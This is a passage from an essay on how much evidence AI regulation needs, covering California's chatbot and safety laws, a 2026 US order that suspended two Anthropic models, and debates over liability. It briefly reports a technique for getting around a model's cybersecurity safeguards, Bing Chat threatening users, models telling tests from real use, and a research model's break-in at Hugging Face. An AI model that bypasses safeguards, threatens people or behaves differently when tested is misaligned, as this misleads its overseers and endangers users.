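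Few other governments collect more. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### A law that followed deaths

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations to meet a user's social needs. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, pointed to the suicide of Sewell Setzer, whose mother campaigned for the bill. While it was pending, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Legislators had identifiable deaths and transcripts, which they did not have for SB 53. But nobody had shown that chatbots raised the suicide rate.

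The duties, which took effect on 1 January 2026, are modest. A company must have a procedure to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must tell users that they are talking to software if they might reasonably think otherwise. If it knows a user is a child, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

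On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm or similar conduct. He feared the bill might effectively ban minors from using such tools at all. Both bills rested on much the same cases. The transcripts could justify the duties in SB 243, but justifying a near-ban required evidence of chatbots' overall effect on children, which nobody had measured.

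From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but they do not have to report how many users they have or what happened to users after a referral.

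If a company's referrals double in a year, it may have gained users, improved its detection or caused distress to more people. One user may also account for dozens of referrals. If companies reported how many Californian users they had and how many of those users received a referral, officials could at least compare companies and years.

### Two models withdrawn on undisclosed evidence

Anthropic released two closely related models in June 2026. It restricted Mythos 5, which had strong hacking abilities, to selected users, and offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards meant to block cybersecurity tasks. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter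 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

The letter cited a statute on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown examines both grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It thinks the models' reported abilities give a finding of unacceptable risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for extending that finding to every foreign person.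 The department also had not previously treated access to software over the internet as an export, and had taken the opposite view in three published opinions since 2009.

The two sides disagreed about what had happened. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the former White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities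 that other public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions other theories, including that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

One demonstration is enough to prove that somebody can get around a safeguard, just as one crash revealed a fault in Cruise's software. But Anthropic had already acknowledged this when it released Fable, saying that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow techniques. The case for withdrawal therefore depended on whether Fable, once someone had got past its safeguards, gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere. Officials could have tested this within days by giving the same task to Fable and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. They may have done so, but they published no result. Anthropic said it had made such a comparison,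 but it had an interest in the answer and its statement gave no data. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported its view in an open letter.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, denied under questioning in Congress in July that the order had resulted from a phone call by Amazon's chief executive. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks", he said, according to S&P Global (2026), and he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. He also said this kind of letter did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. The government may have had good evidence, but nobody outside it can tell whether officials drew a reasonable conclusion from incomplete tests or acted on what the court in the lead case called a hunch.

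A court may not learn what evidence the department had. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from "arbitrary and capricious" review, so the customer has a better chance of successfully challenging the department's legal authority than its evidence. OSHA, by contrast, had to defend its benzene limit with 50 volumes of exhibits.

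The department let selected partners use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a passage of Lutnick's letter that refers to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models but does not explain what had reduced them. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Officials will get information from those reports, but the agreement is private and gives other companies no guidance.

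OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and made it widely available after officials approved in July. Conner (2026) judges that the administration has created a licensing system in practice, in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare. The administration had not published its framework for reviewing new models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Conner made the case at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

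The framework is formally voluntary. It comes from an executive order of 2 June that disclaims any licensing requirement, and the Congressional Research Service also interprets the order as stopping short of one in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Conner argues that Anthropic's treatment ten days later showed every developer the consequences of refusing. Kessler's testimony supports this view, since he told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's path. Conner accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to the secrecy and the lack of a statute. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions if officials disclose them and courts can review them.

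The Atlantic Council article proposes that, before suspending a widely used model, the government make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. A suspension order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The June order lasted 18 days, so the time limit would not have shortened it. The written finding would have mattered more, but "ongoing harm" is a demanding test. Read literally, it would stop officials from acting on a model that could clearly help attackers until somebody had used it in an attack.

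### What outsiders tell regulators

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they adopt it, but export-control letters do not go through this step. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied what evidence the comments contain. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, removed the very short, duplicate and unreadable ones, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

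Businesses wrote more of these 2,664 comments than any other group but supported them with relatively few sources, and only individuals cited less. Comments from universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

These figures count only cited documents, so they don't show that companies had less evidence to offer. A company's most useful evidence may be an unpublished test of its own model, which a comment could describe without citing a document. A long list of references may also support only one position. Tran and colleagues regard civil society groups as "honest brokers" who keep options open, because the groups cite many kinds of source, but the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported.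 They also could not measure whether citations influenced officials, since many of the proposals have not led to a rule.

Preprints, which researchers release before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% had since appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. An agency following President Trump's 2025 order on "gold standard science", which asks for unbiased peer review, might discount much of this material. It would then have to rely on older studies of models that companies had already replaced.

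Regulators also draw on technical standards written by committees of engineers and other specialists. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, and the EU will presume that a company meets the AI Act's requirements to the extent that it follows officially recognised ones. AI standards arguably deserve less weight in court than older standards because the committees writing them have had few accidents to learn from. American engineers wrote their first national code for steam boilers after decades of explosions, so a judge could assume that many of its rules addressed a known cause of death. AI standards may reflect only what committee members, many of whom work for developers, consider reasonable.

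Some AI standards have better support than others, so it matters where each rule came from. The July break-in now supports requirements to isolate a model during hacking tests. Uplift trials give uncertain support to requirements to limit a model's ability to help with weapons. A company that follows a standard with neither kind of support has shown that it did what others in its industry do, which is weaker evidence that its product is safe.

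### Heavier duties and weaker evidence

The table sets out the measures from the lightest duty to the heaviest.

| Measure | Evidence behind it | Main duty | Information it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Expert report, historical analogies, company tests | Publish a safety plan, follow it, report certain incidents | Companies' risk summaries and a few confidential incident reports |
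| SB 243 | Individual suicides and chat transcripts | Block self-harm content, refer users to help | Yearly counts of referrals, without the number of users |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Foreseeable harms from very capable models | Test models and reduce the risks, report serious incidents | Evaluations and incident reports for the AI Office |
| June 2026 order | A reported way around safeguards and an unpublished government evaluation | Stop giving two models to foreign nationals, in effect withdraw them | Private reports to the government |

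American chemical law requires stronger evidence for heavier duties. In the table, the duties get heavier from top to bottom, but the evidence does not get stronger. SB 243 rests on the most concrete cases of harm but requires less than the EU does on the basis of foresight. California and the EU had broadly similar reasons to worry about advanced models, but California requires a description of the safeguards, while the EU can fine a company whose safeguards are inadequate.

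In California, the relationship between evidence and regulation is closer to the chemical model. SB 53 resembles an order to test a chemical because it obtains information from companies on a reasonable suspicion, though it lets them choose the tests. On the same evidence, Newsom approved narrow duties for chatbots and rejected a near-ban. In New York, negotiators dropped the RAISE Act's heaviest provision, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

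The June order is the clearest exception. It imposed the greatest burden, on hundreds of millions of users by Anthropic's count, and the public has seen the least evidence for it. Officials could reverse it, and did so within three weeks, so a mistake would do less harm than under a permanent ban. But the letter applied "until further notice", so neither Anthropic nor its customers could count on a reversal. Secrecy also makes it impossible to rank the order fairly against the laws above it in the table. If the technique really did turn Fable into a working weapon that no other public model could match, the order had better evidence of danger than any of those laws.

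## Should AI regulation wait for stronger evidence?

How much evidence a government needs to regulate AI depends heavily on what it proposes to do. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis and signed SB 53 a year later. He had an expert report by then, but nobody had measured the chance of an AI catastrophe, and SB 53 required much less of companies than SB 1047.

### The evidence dilemma

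Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect and assess. Officials who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers. More than 100 experts guided the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

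The dilemma has two main causes, and waiting would help with only one of them. Researchers can't yet explain how models produce their answers, or reliably predict from tests how a model will behave in use. More research may change that. But companies also know things outsiders don't, such as what data they trained a model on and what safety problems they found, and waiting alone won't make them publish this information. Delay may also make some evidence worse. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Their evidence goes only up to December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face break-in.

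"Stronger evidence" also means different things for different harms. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. No study is needed to establish that AI made a fake image, but there is little systematic data on how many people such images hurt, and that count is what a regulator would be waiting for. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) advises public bodies neither to dismiss harms like these because the data are incomplete nor to overstate their certainty. An AI-enabled epidemic has not yet happened, so waiting for stronger evidence of that harm means waiting for a disaster or for evidence good enough to substitute for one.

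### What companies reveal

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from ever being produced. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce information and cost companies much less.

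"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reports. By its count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute that studies AI risks. California and New York have since enacted several of the others.

They argue for hurrying partly because the existing evidence is selective. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult an ethnic group and easily check whether it worked, but subtler prejudice in how the model describes people often survives.

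Casper and colleagues add that a good record can lead people to ignore danger, and give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. But engineers had already found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, and the night before the launch they warned against flying in the cold. The example therefore supports collecting reports of near misses and giving them to someone whom managers cannot overrule.

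Companies also have a reason not to write such warnings down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice telling firms to be careful about internal documents, because an engineer's email about a design fault may help opponents in a lawsuit. They propose making risk documents compulsory and letting courts compare one developer's documents with another's. Developers would then compete to look careful. This would work only if outsiders could see and check the documents. California requires neither audits nor public incident reports, so the incentive there is much weaker than the one they describe.

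### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues quote three demands for more evidence before the government acts, and ask readers to guess who wrote them. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The three quotations are hard to tell apart. Casper and colleagues argue that in each debate, a call for more research served an industry that wanted to delay regulation.

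The resemblance to the tobacco industry's tactics is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for proof, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong. By 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisers had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, after studies found that the average male smoker ran nine or ten times a non-smoker's risk. The cigarette companies were disputing strong evidence about people who had already died, whereas someone who doubts that AI will cause an epidemic is pointing to evidence that is missing. Casper and colleagues close by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, because when researchers studied silicone breast implants, most of the studies failed to find the diseases that doctors had suspected.

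Tobacco also complicates the claim that process rules carry little risk. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and barred other authorities from requiring a different one. When smokers later sued, the companies cited the warning in their defence. A disclosure law can protect an industry if legislators agree to ban stronger rules in exchange for it.

### Policy that produces its own evidence

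The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that "highly committal" AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a classification of possible policies, and a plan for which policies to adopt under which conditions. Casper and colleagues argued that the milestones were too vague for anyone to know when they had been met. They also objected that five of the 17 co-authors had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

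The group has since disclosed such ties and become much more specific. It wants governments to encourage both developers and outsiders to test models before release, and to make large companies tell the public more about their safety practices. It also wants better monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith, which companies' terms of service often forbid. These proposals overlap heavily with Casper's list. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group for Bengio's report.

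The group's approach needs care where it emphasizes marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% will multiply it by about 2.6, but if developers compare each new model only with the previous one, a trial the size of Active Site's would almost certainly miss any single increase. Comparing every model with the internet alone would avoid this problem.

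The other is the plan that matches policies to conditions. People who disagree about how soon a danger will appear can still agree in advance on what to do if it does. But someone has to define the condition that triggers each policy, and the most likely result of a test is an inconclusive one. Anthropic rewrote its commitments of this kind in 2026, partly because its competitors had not bound themselves in the same way. A law could bind every company at once, but it would still need a rule for inconclusive results.

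### Waiting for harm

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer who writes as prof serious warns of a vicious circle in which officials restrict a technology because they are uncertain about it, the restrictions prevent the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty, and the uncertainty then justifies the restrictions. Rules can also become built into the technology, so repealing a rule is easier than undoing its effects.

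This objection is much stronger against a ban on research than against a duty to report the findings. The essay makes much the same distinction, calling for an observatory with access to companies' data, reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct route to authorities that can change a system or restrict its use. It accepts that tests and near misses should allow action "before people suffer harm". Companies are unlikely to share all this information voluntarily, so the plan requires legislation before the harm appears. By this standard, the July break-in would probably justify new rules on how developers contain their tests, even though it injured nobody.

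The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, expects case-by-case rules for specific uses of AI to work better than general ones. Its paper *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that existing risk rules, which grew out of the precautionary principle, suit older AI systems trained for narrow jobs but not large language models. Rules for specific uses are sensible for a hospital or an employer, where a regulator can see what the system does and compare its errors with a doctor's or a recruiter's. But they leave a gap where the danger comes from the model itself. The research model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was not on sale and had no application to regulate. A person who wants help with a weapon can also ask a general chatbot instead of using a product that the rules classify as dangerous.

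The law professor Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, wants even fewer new rules. He argues that innovation should proceed until it "demonstrably causes harm", and that the ordinary law of negligence, defective products and fraud can then deal with it. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to plan well is scattered among millions of people and much of it can never reach a central authority. Dickinson also fears that large companies will shape any AI law to suit themselves. The small social network Bluesky left Mississippi when the state required social networks to verify users' ages.

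One of his examples weakens his argument. He warns legislators against acting without knowledge by pointing out that, after a century of study, researchers still don't know whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people. But if researchers can't settle that question with a century of data on a common habit, legislators who wait for demonstrated harm may never act, and people will bear the risk the whole time.

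Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% yearly risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average loss to society is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its average loss is $100 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, however well the courts work. This problem mostly disappears for smaller harms, such as defamation by a chatbot or a crash involving one car, and Dickinson's case is much stronger there.

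### Who can prove harm in court?

Leaving AI to the courts also assumes that injured people can prove what happened to them. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), claimants often have to show why a company's model or records matter before they can see them, but they can't show this without seeing them. The company may also have updated or retired the model by then.

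Their best figures concern TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular person. Defendants asked for its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. A California court reasoned in 2015 that published descriptions of the method were enough. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021, partly because the program's developer had written six of the seven published studies supporting it. The court also knew that an audit of a similar program had found an undocumented design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

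We can't use the figure of 21 out of 24 to estimate how often claimants against AI companies will fail, because TrueAllele is only one program and most AI lawsuits are not disputes over DNA evidence in criminal trials. The cases do show that a court can refuse access for reasons that would apply equally to a language model. Cen and colleagues think claimants can sometimes manage without seeing the model's inner workings if they get user logs, permission to query the system and enough computing power to run their own tests.

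Dickinson concedes that AI's complexity can prevent a claimant from proving negligence, and suggests remedies from existing law. Courts could hold companies strictly liable, which requires no proof of fault. They could also presume negligence when an accident is a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. In lawsuits over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves, a court let the claims proceed even though the claimants' expert could not identify the precise software fault. The presumption would help much less after a suicide, because suicides often happen without anybody's negligence.

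Dickinson's history of the elevator shows how long court remedies can take. He presents early elevator laws as a panicky addition to legal principles that already worked. Yet in an 1880 case he cites, a New Yorker who had fallen down an elevator shaft lost because no evidence showed how the door came to be open. In 1895 Wisconsin's highest court rejected a claim against a manufacturer because the claimant had no contract with it. Strict liability for defective products came only in the mid-twentieth century. Dickinson gives no figures on whether the elevator laws reduced accidents or slowed construction, so his account can't show that they were a mistake.

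### Boilers, medicines and meat

Critics of early AI laws often cite older laws that failed. Steamboat laws are a common example, because Congress passed them in 1838, 1852 and 1871 before it had a system that lasted. Boats kept exploding after the 1838 act, which required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but did not define "safe". The act also left local judges to appoint the inspectors, when many people who understood boilers had a stake in building them.

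Congress had both accident experience and research when it passed the 1838 act, however. The Commissioner of Patents later counted more than 2,500 deaths from steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, and about 150 people had died on the *Moselle* less than three months before the act passed. The Treasury had helped pay for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, which in 1836 proposed a law with regular pressure tests. Congress left out the tests but included one strong provision, which treated a burst boiler as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, much as Dickinson suggests for AI.

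The 1852 act required the pressure tests, set standards for boiler materials and required engineers to be licensed. It drew on the work of Alfred Guthrie, an engineer who had examined some 200 boats at his own expense. The act did not prevent the loss of the *Sultana* in 1865, when the overloaded boat's badly repaired boiler exploded and killed between 1,100 and 1,800 people, mostly Union soldiers returning from prison camps. That disaster mainly shows poor enforcement of existing rules. Congress created a stronger national inspection service in 1871.

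The food and drug laws of 1906 also followed well-known harm, and they had gaps because of what Congress chose to regulate. The Pure Food and Drug Act required honest labels but no safety tests. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. Officials could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Congress then required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

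In *United States v. Lexington Mill & Elevator Co.*, a 1914 case about bleached flour, the Supreme Court set a fairly low standard of proof under the 1906 act. The act covered added poisons that "may" make food injurious, and the Court held that the government had to show only that the flour might harm someone, including children and the sick, given how people eat it. Some critics nevertheless cite the decision when they blame the courts for setting too high a standard.

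Meat inspection had the opposite fault. The 1906 law put federal inspectors in slaughterhouses, where they judged carcasses by sight, smell and touch, which do not detect bacteria. The government added routine bacterial testing only in 1996, three years after contaminated hamburgers had killed four children. This supports Dickinson's fear that rules stay in force after the knowledge behind them is out of date, though the government fixed the problem by improving the rule.

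Critics cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 as an early rule that went too far. It required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle and set a speed limit of two miles an hour in towns. Parliament had in mind steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, some of which had already killed people, but the law later applied to light motor cars too. Parliament dropped the national flag requirement in 1878 and freed light vehicles from the remaining restrictions in 1896. The first practical petrol cars appeared in 1886, so the law could have delayed them by at most about ten years, not the thirty given in some accounts.

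None of these laws tests whether rules made before any accidents fail. A better test is the US government's 1976 guidelines on splicing genes between species. Scientists had asked for caution before anyone had fallen ill. The first guidelines were strict, but officials relaxed them within a few years as experiments turned out to be safe, and genetic engineering flourished. We can't tell whether the guidelines prevented any harm. However, they applied to researchers with government grants, who had less reason to resist than companies racing to sell a product.

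Like case reports of illness, lists of failed laws also overrepresent memorable cases. People remember the red flag laws for early motor vehicles and the comic-book panic of the 1950s because those rules look foolish now. Learning how often early rules fail would require counting the ones that worked, and also the dangers that governments ignored for too long.

### Where the sides agree

The positions are closer on reporting than on restrictions.

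| Who | Reporting duties for AI companies | Restrictions before anyone is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Yes, now | Possible, though ignorance can justify delay |
| Bommasani's group | Yes, with more information made public | Only on strong evidence |
| prof serious | Yes, including near misses | Yes, if tests or near misses reveal a credible danger |
| Dickinson | Prefers general law to AI-specific duties | Rarely |

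Agreement on reporting matches US chemical law, which requires less proof to order testing of a substance than to ban it. But it leaves open who should see the reports. Casper and Bommasani's group both want the public to see much of what companies report, whereas California keeps its incident reports confidential. None of them pays much attention to measuring how much AI is used, and without that figure a longer list of incidents will not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

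Companies may fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that any such laws would pass because the information persuaded people, and that a democracy should not be protected from information about the products it uses. Dickinson's worry about small firms is harder to dismiss, but legislators can partly address it, as California did by placing most of SB 53's duties on the largest developers.

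The hardest disagreement is over models that anyone can download. Watching closely and acting quickly works only while a company can still change a model or switch it off, which it can't do after publishing the weights. Bengio and colleagues add that users can also remove the safeguards more easily. A regulator who wants to prevent misuse therefore has to decide before release, based on whatever the tests have shown by then. The observatory that prof serious proposes could deliver those test results in time, but the essay doesn't specify how much evidence should stop a release. Casper's 15 measures don't either, because none of them restricts what a developer may publish.
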